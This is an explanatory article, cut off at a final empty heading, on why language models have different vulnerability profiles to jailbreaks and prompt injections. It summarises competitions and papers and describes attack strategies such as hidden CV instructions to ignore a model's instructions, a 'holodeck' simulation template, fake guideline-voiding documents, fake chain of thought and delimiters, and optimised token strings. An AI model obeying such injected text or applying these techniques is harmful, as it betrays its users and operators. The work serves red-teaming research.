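# Why different language models are vulnerable to different adversarial inputs

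## What is a vulnerability profile, and how are two compared?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train the model to predict an enormous body of text (pretraining), then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests (post-training). Models from one developer that share a line of training data and methods form a family, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini or Alibaba's Qwen. Refusals are imperfect in all of these families. With the right wording, people can get a model to do something that its developer, user or operator (the business that deploys it in a product) does not want. Inputs written for that purpose are called adversarial inputs.

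Testers usually report only the percentage of attacks that worked on each model, not which attacks worked. Two models that each fail on 10% of attacks may fail on the same attacks or on different ones, and anyone who wants to use one model to check the other needs to know which.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and manipulation

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Suppose a user asks for the full lyrics of a recent song, and the model refuses on copyright grounds. The user then asks for a scene from a play in which a character sings the whole song. If the model prints the lyrics, the second prompt is a jailbreak.

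A prompt injection is an instruction from an attacker that a model follows against its user's or operator's wishes. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction in. For example, a shop tells its chatbot to discuss only the shop's goods, a customer writes that those instructions have expired and asks for a limerick, and the chatbot writes one. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides the instruction in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. This can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary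 between them, and predicts what comes next.

Jailbreaks and injections serve attackers who want different things, though *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that people often confuse the two. A jailbreaker is normally the user, trying to get forbidden content. A third party writes an indirect injection, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that the user is in many cases the one harmed.

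Manipulation is the use of pressure or persuasion in conversation to get a model to give a wrong answer or do something forbidden. For example, a user asks for 7 × 8, and the model answers 56. The user replies that he has taught mathematics for thirty years and the answer is 54, and he keeps insisting until the model agrees. Manipulation can also be used to jailbreak a model. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes earlier work in which emotional appeals, claims of authority and logical justification substantially raised jailbreak success, and in which stronger models could be more susceptible than weaker ones.

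### From a success rate to a profile

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts against a system that are judged successful. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, computed it for 13 models from about 272,000 attempts in a public competition. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models.

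Studies differ in what they count as a successful attack. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the model had carried out the harmful action and a second model, acting as judge, found no sign of it in the final reply to the user. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate whose meaning depends on the attacks chosen, the definition of success and the rule for combining repeated attempts. The choice of judge alone can change the rate greatly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored attacks written in less common languages at 96.0% with a keyword check and at 2.7% with a model as judge.

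A vulnerability profile lists how often each attack succeeds against a model. An attack can be a single prompt or a whole method. The profiles in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cover more than 3,200 jailbreak prompts. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) tested 30 methods on 10 models and found success "extremely uneven across attacks", even on the newer and stronger models. It warned that a single robustness score "can hide large pockets of vulnerability".

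A method is a rather coarse entry in a vulnerability profile. In two families of jailbreak examined in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), changing the template or the settings made the attack work on prompts where the best single version had failed. A developer who patches against the reported version would leave the model vulnerable on those prompts.

### Ten prompts

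Suppose, for now, that each of ten attack prompts either breaks a model or does not. Three prompts break model A and three break model B, so the attack success rate is 30% for both. The table shows three ways this could happen, and adds a weaker model C that six of the prompts break. A cross marks a prompt that breaks the model.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Success rate | Correlation with A |
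|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | × | × | × | | | | | | | | 30% | |
| B, same three | × | × | × | | | | | | | | 30% | 1 |
| B, one shared | | | × | × | × | | | | | | 30% | 0.05 |
| B, none shared | | | | × | × | × | | | | | 30% | −0.43 |
| C | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | | | 60% | 0.53 |

The last column is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two profiles rise and fall exactly together, 0 when they have no linear relation and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. For yes-or-no records statisticians call it phi. If *a* and *b* are the shares of prompts that break each model and *s* is the share that breaks both, then

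r = (s − ab) / √( a(1 − a) · b(1 − b) ).

With *a* = *b* = 0.3, the denominator is 0.21. Three shared prompts give (0.3 − 0.09)/0.21 = 1, one gives 0.01/0.21, or about 0.05, and none gives −0.09/0.21, or about −0.43. One shared prompt is about what coincidence would produce, because two random sets of three out of ten overlap on 0.9 prompts on average. *s* is also the chance that both models fail together, which matters later for combining models.

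### Transfer and nested failures

An attack transfers when it is found on one model, the source, and also breaks another, the target. All three attacks that break A also break C, so transfer from A to C is 100%. Only three of the six attacks that break C also break A, so transfer from C to A is 50%. The two rates differ because each divides the same overlap of three prompts by the number of attacks that worked on the source.

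The 100% transfer rate from A to C is partly due to C's weakness, since an attack picked at random from the ten would break C 60% of the time. Dividing each transfer rate by the percentage of the ten attacks that break the target gives 100/60 from A to C and 50/30 from C to A, both about 1.67. The transfer rates differ because C breaks more often than A, while the shared ratio measures how much the same attacks tend to break both models.

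A and C have nested failures, meaning that every attack that breaks the stronger model also breaks the weaker one. Their correlation is only 0.53, the highest value the formula allows for failure rates of 30% and 60%. This maximum falls quickly as the rates move apart. If 1% of prompts break one model and 50% break another, perfectly nested failures give a correlation of about 0.10.

A low correlation can therefore tell us very little when one of the two systems rarely fails. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports correlations between pairs of seven safeguards, which are components placed around a model to block attacks. One of them, a separate guard model, blocked almost everything, so it had few failures to correlate with those of the others. Pairs that included it had correlations between 0.014 and 0.110, compared with 0.488 to 0.646 for all other pairs.

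Real models can come fairly close to nesting. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks from a competition in which Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had broken the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. If nesting were strict and an attack that works once worked every time, the first figures would be 100%.

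### Why one answer per prompt is not enough

A model can respond differently to the same request because it chooses each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices). A judge classified each response as refusal, partial help or compliance, and 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's models, the verdict on a single response matched the verdict based on many samples 92.5% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated on borderline requests. Requests for copyrighted text were the worst affected, with 89% of them unstable. Borderline requests are also where one would expect two models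 to differ, so the noise is greatest where a comparison of profiles most needs precision.

Transfer rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how often an attack works on its source model. In the competition reruns, many attacks failed on the model they had originally broken. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models, and on several weaker models, succeeded in 50% or more of reruns. A 50% transfer rate is a good result for an attack that works half the time on its source model, but a poor one for an attack that works every time.

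The remedy is to sample each prompt repeatedly and then choose how to combine the answers. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) drew ten responses per prompt and had a judge score each from 0 to 1. The mean score, which they call strength, reflects how dependably the prompt works. The highest score, which they call success, reflects the worst case. The two can differ widely. For example, a prompt that breaks a model on 10% of tries has a 65% chance of breaking it at least once in ten.

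Even with repeated sampling, some noise remains, and it pushes correlations between similar models towards zero. Suppose we test one model twice on a long list of prompts, half of which break it 80% of the time and half 20%. The two true profiles are identical, so their correlation should be 1. With one response per prompt in each test, the expected correlation is about 0.36. With 20 responses per prompt, it rises to about 0.92.

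Spearman's correction removes this effect. It uses each model's reliability, which is the correlation between two separate measurements of that model's profile. The corrected correlation is the observed one divided by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the example, the observed correlation and both reliabilities are 0.36, so the corrected value is 0.36/√(0.36 × 0.36) = 1, which is the true value. For two different models with an observed correlation of 0.70 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the corrected value is 0.70/√0.72, or about 0.82.

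Chang and colleagues took 20 responses per prompt. To estimate reliability, they correlated a profile built from the odd-numbered responses with one built from the even-numbered responses. Each half has only ten responses per prompt, so they estimated the reliability of the full 20-response profile with the standard formula 2*h*/(1 + *h*), where *h* is the correlation between the halves.

The correction only deals with random noise. If a judge makes the same mistake every time, reliability stays high but the profile is wrong. The average non-refusal rate was 0.528 according to Chang and colleagues' main judge, and an audit of its labels lowered that to 0.278. Chang and colleagues also labelled a sample of responses by hand to check that the agreement between models didn't come from the judge.

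### One shared strength, or weak points of each model's own?

Two rival hypotheses make different predictions about profiles. On one of them, attacks differ mainly in a single shared strength. Every attack has a strength, every model has a resistance, and the gap between the two settles how often the attack works. Statisticians write this as the Rasch model, which first served to score exams:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength − resistance)).

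If this is right, two models with equal success rates on the same list have the same resistance, and so the same profile. Their corrected correlation should be 1. If the rates differ, the inputs that break the more resistant model should also break the other, apart from chance.

The rival hypothesis is that each model has its own weak points. An attack could then succeed against a model that resists nearly every other attack, yet fail against a model that most attacks break. Two models with equal attack success rates could also have quite different profiles.

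There is early support for both. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) resubmitted each request in many altered versions until one worked, and ranked requests by the number of versions needed. The rankings on different models mostly correlated at 0.6 to 0.8, so some requests are harder to jailbreak whatever the model. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used the Rasch model and a handful of test prompts to predict the jailbreak success rates of unfamiliar models drawn from a pool of 79. The predictions were good, and they improved when the raw score on the test prompts and a measure of how similarly the models respond were added. With five prompts, the average error fell from 12.5 to 10.8 percentage points. Because the study predicted each model's overall rate, it gives only indirect evidence about which prompts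 break a particular model.

The competition organisers found evidence of both shared and family-specific weaknesses in one dataset. A single template, which told the model it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes on nine models. They attributed this to "shared aspects of major LLMs", such as the way developers train them to follow instructions. But the strategies that worked best on openly downloadable models were partly different from those that worked best on Claude and GPT, so they suggested that model families may have "very unique weak points". *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) similarly reports that some building blocks of expert-made jailbreaks work nearly everywhere, while others work only on certain models and subjects.

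Chang and colleagues separate differences in attack strength from weak points specific to a model. In 1,212 of their prompts, each of 91 jailbreak templates appears with different harmful requests, and each of 300 requests appears in different templates. For every model, they estimate how strong each template is and how hard each request is to refuse, then subtract both from the profile. The remainder is specific to particular pairings of template and request. If attacks differed only in strength, the remainders should differ between models by little more than noise. If models have weak points of their own, the remainder should recur when the same model is tested again and differ between models.

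## Do attacks that break one model also break others?

Transfer tests are one way to decide between a single shared strength and weak points specific to each model.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena is the public competition whose success rates appeared above. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with several AI developers and British and American government institutes, including CAISI, the AI centre at NIST. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants attacked the 13 models in 41 scenarios for a share of $40,000 in prizes.

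In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker must get the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Other scenarios involve a coding agent that reads files an attacker has altered, or a model that uses a web page through screenshots and mouse clicks. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the injection and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Real attackers would rarely have this information. The models also ran without the filters that some vendors normally add. The rates are therefore closer to an upper limit for single-turn attacks than to a forecast of real incidents.

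About 3% of attempts succeeded. The three Claude models were among the most resistant. Of the three, Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, in all 37 scored scenarios, but broke Opus in only 13. They chose which model to attack, but the platform hid the models' names and shuffled them for each person, so participants could not choose by reputation. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

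The organisers then took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They added two models that had not been in the competition and ran each attack once on every model that could handle it, including the one it came from. The table shows their reported results for attacks from six of the source models.

| Attacks found on | Number | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
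|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% or more | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 | 109, 163, 182 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that broke more resistant models were generally more likely to break other models too. Attacks that broke less resistant models could still break similarly weak ones, but rarely broke strong ones. The organisers have released 95 attacks on Qwen that broke none of the closed models, whose weights the public cannot download.

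Dziemian and colleagues warn that these figures may overstate transfer, because participants could take an attack that worked on one model and adapt it for the next. An attack credited to Opus may have been developed on Gemini first, in which case its success on Gemini is no surprise. The 50 most active participants also produced about 88% of the activity, so the table largely reflects the habits of a few people.

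The 44 attacks on Opus come from the minority of scenarios in which anyone managed to break it. The harmful action in those scenarios may be easy to trigger on any model, in which case some of the attacks' success on other models would be due to the scenario rather than the wording.

Weak models also supplied most of the attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro contributed 344 and Opus only 44, or 1.6% of the total. Dziemian and colleagues report that the full set broke Opus 2.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% and Qwen3 VL 53%. These rates mostly measure how well the models resist attacks that were good enough to break a weak model. If every source had supplied the same number of attacks, the share from Opus would be nearly five times as large, and the rates would probably be higher.

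Newer releases have since replaced all of these models. Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now has a separate report on each model it covers, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. The reports give updated success rates, but these cannot show whether an attack that breaks one model also breaks others.

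### Widely successful templates and family-specific strategies

The Arena's organisers looked for attacks that worked almost unchanged on many models. They converted the text of each successful attack into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then linked attacks with very similar vectors and kept the groups that spanned at least three scenarios. This left five groups. The largest was the simulation template mentioned earlier, which presents the conversation as a "holodeck" with a fake control panel. Its 63 variants worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, on nine models. Another, which imitated a formal document voiding the model's guidelines, worked in eight scenarios on five models. A third, which placed harmless content such as a job application before the malicious command, worked on nine models but in only three scenarios.

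A single participant wrote all the attacks in the holodeck group, and three of the other groups also had one author each. The holodeck template's spread across nine models therefore partly reflects one person's persistence. The grouping also included only successful attacks, so it can't show how often the same template failed. Still, a template that works on nine models from several developers is very unlikely to depend on a quirk of one model.

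The organisers also had language models label every attempt with the strategies it used, from a list of 27. Success rates ranged from 1.6% for emotional appeals to 4.3% for fake chain of thought, which is text that imitates the model's own reasoning. Fake chain of thought was among the three most successful strategies against Claude models, GPT models and openly downloadable models. Claude and GPT models were also relatively susceptible to fake delimiters, which imitate the marks that separate the parts of a conversation. Apart from fake chain of thought, the strategies that worked best against the open models were different.

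The suggestion that model families have their own weak points rests on this ranking, which is weak evidence. Most of the 27 rates lie between 3% and 4%, attempts had four labels on average, and one prolific participant with a favourite strategy could shift that strategy's rate. The order also changed in the reruns, where fake delimiters succeeded about 30% of the time and fake chain of thought 27%. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that fake reasoning may transfer less well between models because they format their reasoning differently.

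An earlier contest on the same platform offers better evidence about model families. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in March and April 2025, using both direct and indirect injections, and that more than 60,000 succeeded. In the transfer tests, attacks found on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 transferred best, while Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini were easily broken by attacks found on other models. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the contest, gave transfer rates of 15% to 50%, depending on the model.

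Attacks transferred at high rates between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. If transfer rates differed only because some attacks are stronger than others, they would depend on how resistant the models are, not on who made them. But models from the same developer often have similar resistance, so transfer rates alone cannot fully separate the effect of a shared developer from that of similar resistance.

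### The same attacks for every model

Reuse and uneven effort matter less when researchers write the attacks in advance and run all of them on every model. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models this way as they operated copies of sites such as Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. It combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 injection templates to make 630 injections. Each template paired a persuasion principle, such as an appeal to authority, with a known method of manipulating language models. An injection succeeded if the model clicked the attacker's button or link.

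Of the injections, 13% worked on GPT-5 and 43% on DeepSeek-R1. Those that broke GPT-5 succeeded on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that broke DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker should develop attacks on the most robust model and expect them to work on weaker ones.

The published percentages are precise enough to recover the number of injections behind each one. The next table compares the 80 injections that broke GPT-5 with those that broke each of the other models. The coincidence column shows how many injections would break both models if their failures were unrelated.

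| Other model | Injections that broke it | Shared with GPT-5 | Shared by coincidence | Transfer from GPT-5 | Transfer to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 59 | 13 | 74% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 72 | 16 | 90% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 65 | 22 | 81% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 63 | 24 | 79% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 71 | 35 | 89% | 26% |

The overlap is far larger than chance would produce, so these models share weaknesses. The difference between the two directions is much less informative, because it comes only from the models' different numbers of failures, as it did for models A and C. Even if every injection that broke a more resistant model had also broken DeepSeek, DeepSeek's average transfer rate would have been only 49%, because the other models have fewer failures. The observed 39.1% is not far below that maximum. An attacker with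 a limited number of tries would still do better with attacks that broke GPT-5, but DeepSeek's low rate does not mean that its failures are unique to it.

Some of the overlap arises because each injection used either a button or a hyperlink, and buttons worked much better on every model. Buttons accounted for 77 of the 80 injections that broke GPT-5 and 191 of the 273 that broke DeepSeek. If about half of all the injections used buttons, this difference alone would raise the expected overlap between the two models from 35 to about 47. The remaining 24 or so shared injections must have something else in common, such as an easy task or persuasive wording.

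Llama 4 Maverick fell for only 17% of the injections, fewer than Claude Sonnet 3.7 did, but it also completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks when there was no attack. Some of its apparent resistance may be because it couldn't operate the websites.

### Jailbreaks across thirteen methods

Jailbreaks also transfer, but how often depends heavily on the method. *SoK*, a May 2026 survey of jailbreaks by Xu, Hu and colleagues, used 13 methods to write prompts against four source models: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and small Qwen and Llama models. It then tested the prompts on three other open models. Average success ranged from 3.7% for CipherChat, which puts requests into a cipher, to 43.4% for LLM-Adaptive, which searches for wording that makes the model begin its answer with a word such as "Sure".

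These figures include prompts that had failed on the source model, unlike the figures from the Arena and TRAP. Xu and colleagues also report a transfer ratio, a method's success rate on the target divided by its success rate on the source. The average ratio was above 1 for three methods and highest for DrAttack, at 2.62. The researchers suggest that prompts written against a cautious model may fail on it but still break a less cautious one.

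That may happen, but averaging ratios exaggerates it. DrAttack succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 2.5% of the time, and dividing by a number that small can produce a huge ratio from a modest result. A steadier measure is a method's average success rate on the targets divided by its average on the four sources, using the survey's main results. For DrAttack that is 11.4% over 26.1%, or 0.44. By this measure, all 13 methods are less successful on the targets than on the sources, with ratios from 0.13 for CipherChat to 0.74 for PAP, which relies on persuasion.

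### Machine-optimised attacks

Some attacks are strings of apparent gibberish that a computer has tuned against a particular model. In 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues reported that such strings, added to the end of a request, could be universal, meaning that one string works for many requests, and transferable, meaning that it works on models it was not tuned on. The finding raised the prospect that anyone could develop an attack using a free model and then use it against a commercial one.

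*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested how well prompt injection attacks transfer between models. Its method, GCG, surrounds the attacker's instruction with 30 tokens (words or word fragments), 15 on each side. At each step it uses the model's gradients to propose replacement tokens, tries 256 candidates and keeps the one that makes the desired reply most likely. The researchers ran 800 steps on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They then selected strings that had worked at least once on that model and tried them on seven others, with six runs per string.

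Strings tuned for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B. The success rate of strings tuned to work across many tasks fell less, from 47.5% to 36.0%. On the much larger Qwen3-235B, single-task strings still succeeded 24.4% of the time and multi-task strings 29.6%. Both kinds succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

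The near-total failure on GPT-5 is weaker evidence of a boundary between model families than it seems, because GPT-5 resists almost all attacks. Even the best attack that the same study developed directly against GPT-5 succeeded only 4.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash provides better evidence. TRAP injections succeeded against it 30% of the time, so it is not especially resistant, yet the single-task strings worked on it only 1.9% of the time and the multi-task strings 7.7%. The tests differ, but the contrast suggests that much of the strings' effectiveness was specific to Qwen.

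However, computer-tuned attacks sometimes work on models outside the family they were tuned on. Wu, Wang and colleagues (*JailBound*, November 2026) tuned readable jailbreak prompts on Qwen2.5-14B and converted the results back into text. The prompts succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1, 41.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and 60.6% on Qwen3.5-9B.

The high figure for Qwen3.5-9B largely reflects the starting prompts, which broke that model 35.4% of the time before any tuning, compared with 21.4% for Llama. Tuning on a Qwen model helped about as much outside the Qwen family as inside it. It added about 25 percentage points on Qwen3.5-9B and 23 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 20 on Llama and 28 on Google's Gemma 3. One plausible reason these results differ from those for the GCG strings is that these attacks begin as meaningful text, which other models can also interpret.

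Wu and colleagues also ran two versions of the search. One looked for prompts that worked best on the Qwen source model, and the other for prompts near the point where that model switches between refusing and complying. The second version succeeded less often on the source (58.0% against 64.5%) but transferred better to every other model. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded 25.5% of the time, against 16.1% for the first. This suggests that attacks don't have a single strength that applies to all models, since the version that did better on the source did worse on the others.

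### Attackers trained on 2026 models

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it whenever one succeeded. Training it directly against GPT-5.6-Terra failed because no injection ever worked, leaving nothing to reward. They then trained it on GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna and finally Terra, in that order. The finished attacker broke Terra with 18.3% of its injections and succeeded within ten tries in 45.0% of test cases.

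Without further training, the same attacker also broke six models it had not been trained against. Its success rate within ten tries was 95.4% on DeepSeek-v4-flash, 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna, 35.5% on Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2 and 21.8% on Gemini-3.6-flash. Before its training, the attacker had almost never succeeded against any of them. Attackers trained only on weak models did not transfer to stronger models in the same way. One trained to beat GPT-4o-mini almost never succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, and continued training against Luna raised its success rate within ten tries to only 1.4%.

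This agrees with the Arena, but the kind of transfer is different. The attacker writes new injections for each case, so its skill carries over rather than a fixed text. Blocking every injection that had worked on Terra might therefore not stop the attacker.

Yin and colleagues then trained the attacker further on Muse-Spark-1.2, and the share of its injections that worked on that model rose from 14.2% to 61.9%. On the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, which the attacker had not trained on, the share rose from 6.7% to 45.4%. The two versions probably share weak points that the attacker learned to exploit, although the extra training may also have made it a better attacker in general.

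### Are the failures nested?

In the Arena, the 44 attacks that had broken Opus failed on weaker models between 19% and 56% of the time. Many of those attacks also failed when the organisers reran them on Opus, so the results may not rule out nesting, in which attacks that break a stronger model also break weaker ones.

A fairer test compares the transfer rates with the rerun rate on Opus. If attacks differ only in strength, each one should work at least as often on a weaker model as on Opus, so the transfer rate should be no lower than the rerun rate, which was 50% or more. The lowest transfer rate was 44%. If the rerun rate was close to 50%, the shortfall is about three of the 44 attacks, which could easily be chance. The results are therefore compatible with attacks differing only in strength, but they do not establish it, because participants may have first developed the attacks on weaker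 models.

TRAP allows more comparisons because it tested all six models on the same injections. Across the 15 possible pairs of models, 67% to 90% of the injections that broke the more resistant model also broke the other, with an average of 77%. This share would be 100% if the failures were strictly nested, meaning that every injection that broke the more resistant model also broke the other. It would be between 17% and 43% if the failures were unrelated, so the failures are much closer to nested than to unrelated.

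It is unclear how much of the remaining gap is noise, because Korgul and colleagues ran the full set only once. They repeated a sample of 120 tasks three times and found that the overall success rate varied by less than 3%. This suggests that the rates are fairly stable, but two runs can have the same rate and fail on different injections.

One result in TRAP hints that some weaknesses are specific to individual models. Overall, 192 injections worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 128 on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Yet of the 80 that worked on GPT-5, 72 also worked on Claude and only 63 on Gemini. If the models differed only in overall robustness, more of those 80 should have worked on Gemini than on Claude. The difference is only about twice what chance would typically produce, so it is weak evidence at best.

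The jailbreak survey contains much larger reversals. Averaged over its 13 methods, attacks succeeded 23% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 59% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. CipherChat reversed the order, succeeding 42.5% of the time on Claude and 9.5% on GPT-3.5, perhaps because the older model was worse at reading ciphers. ReNeLLM, which disguises a harmful request as part of a harmless task, succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude and never on Qwen2.5-Max, even though Qwen2.5-Max was more vulnerable on average. The ReNeLLM reversal is harder to interpret because ReNeLLM adapts its prompts to each target, which CipherChat does not, and because a success rate of exactly zero may come from a filter in front of the model.

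Two of the 2026 models also swap rank depending on the task. Yin and colleagues divided their test cases by type of task. On GitHub tasks, their attacker succeeded within ten tries in 80.0% of cases on GPT-6-Luna and 46.7% on Muse-Spark-1.2. On shopping tasks, the rates were 15.0% and 25.0%. If the two models differed only in overall resistance, the same one would have been weaker on both types of task.

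## Why do some attacks carry over between models?

Researchers first asked this question about image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "dog" and "truck". Changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a dog for a truck, and the altered photograph often fools other classifiers too. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues attributed this to "non-robust features", faint patterns that people don't see but that predict a picture's category well. Classifiers trained on similar pictures learn many of the same patterns, so an attack that adds one of these patterns to a picture fools every classifier that relies on it.

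In one experiment, researchers altered photographs in ways people couldn't see until a classifier mislabelled them, then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs with the wrong labels. The labels made no sense to people, but the new classifier still did well on ordinary photographs, so the invisible patterns must have carried real information about the categories.

On this account, attacks transfer because models learn similar things from similar data. Attacks on language models might instead transfer because developers train refusals in similar ways and leave similar gaps. Angell and colleagues, whose measures of jailbreak strength and success appeared earlier, tried to find out how much of the transfer comes from the way models represent text in general, rather than from their safety training.

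### Internal representations

A language model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the tokens before it. By the later layers, the vector for the last token of a prompt reflects the whole prompt, and the model uses it to predict the next token. These intermediate vectors are the model's internal representations, also called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, each has 4,096 numbers. Prompts that the model treats as related tend to have vectors close together.

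A jailbreak may work by exploiting a flaw in how a model represents the prompt. For example, if a request for a phishing email is rewritten as a scene in a play, the model might represent it more like a request for fiction than a request for help with a crime. If a second model represents prompts in much the same way, the same wording should mislead it too.

Testing this requires comparing the models' representations, but their vectors can't be compared directly. Llama 3.1 70B's vectors contain 8,192 numbers and the 8B model's contain 4,096. Even when two models' vectors are the same length, the tenth number in one need not correspond to the tenth in the other. Angell and colleagues therefore compared which prompts have nearby vectors in each model. Their measure, mutual *k*-nearest neighbours, comes from work by Huh and colleagues on the "platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that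 models trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on similar representations.

They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and recorded the last token's vector about four-fifths of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest vectors. The similarity of two models is then

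similarity = neighbours on both models' lists / neighbours on either model's list,

counted over all 10,000 prompts. If two models agree on 44 of the 100 neighbours on average, the two lists together contain 156 different prompts, and the similarity is 44/156, or 0.28. Identical models would score 1. Models with unrelated representations would agree on about one neighbour per prompt by luck and score about 0.005. Real pairs rarely scored above 0.5, which corresponds to 67 shared neighbours.

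The researchers kept all of these prompts harmless because a high score on harmful ones might only have meant that two models refuse the same things.

### Similar models and shared weak points

The experiment covered 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, then drew ten responses to each prompt from every model, about two million in total. A jailbreak counted as successful on the target if the highest score among its ten responses was at least 0.5.

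For each pair of models, the researchers then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. They used AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that broke the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. Unlike a transfer rate, AUROC does not rise just because the target is easy to break, since it only compares prompts on the same target. The researchers averaged the values for the two directions for each pair.

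No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer by this measure. Some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similar representations are not necessary for it. One would expect this if some attacks are stronger than others on any model. But if that were all that mattered, an attack's strength on the source model would predict its success on the target equally well for every pair, apart from noise, however similar the two models were.

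In a February talk on the work, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose and said similarity might be a proxy for something else. Model family is an obvious candidate, because pairs from the same family scored higher on similarity. Models in a family often share training data, or one has been trained on another's outputs. They may also share safety training, which would give them the same vulnerabilities even if they represented harmless text differently.

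The relation was much tighter, and roughly linear, among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The researchers take this as a sign that the effect grows with scale. However, only six of the 20 models are that large: three Llamas, two Qwens and one Gemma. They make 15 distinct pairs, and the four pairs within a family could account for much of the slope.

Two small models may also have similar profiles because they lack the same skills. Some of the 33 strategies encode the request in base64, which replaces ordinary text with a string of letters and digits. The judge gave high scores only to responses that were both harmful and useful, so a model that can't decode base64 scores the same as one that decodes it and refuses.

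Someone in Angell's audience raised a more basic objection, that refusal training would barely change a Llama model's representations of harmless prompts. The versions before and after training would therefore count as very similar, even though only the later one refuses harmful requests. Angell accepted that such counterexamples are possible, but replied that harmless prompts make for a harder test, so a correlation found with them is stronger evidence. That is fair, but all 20 models had been through safety training, so the experiment could not show what happens when only one of the two models being compared has.

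### Personas and ciphers

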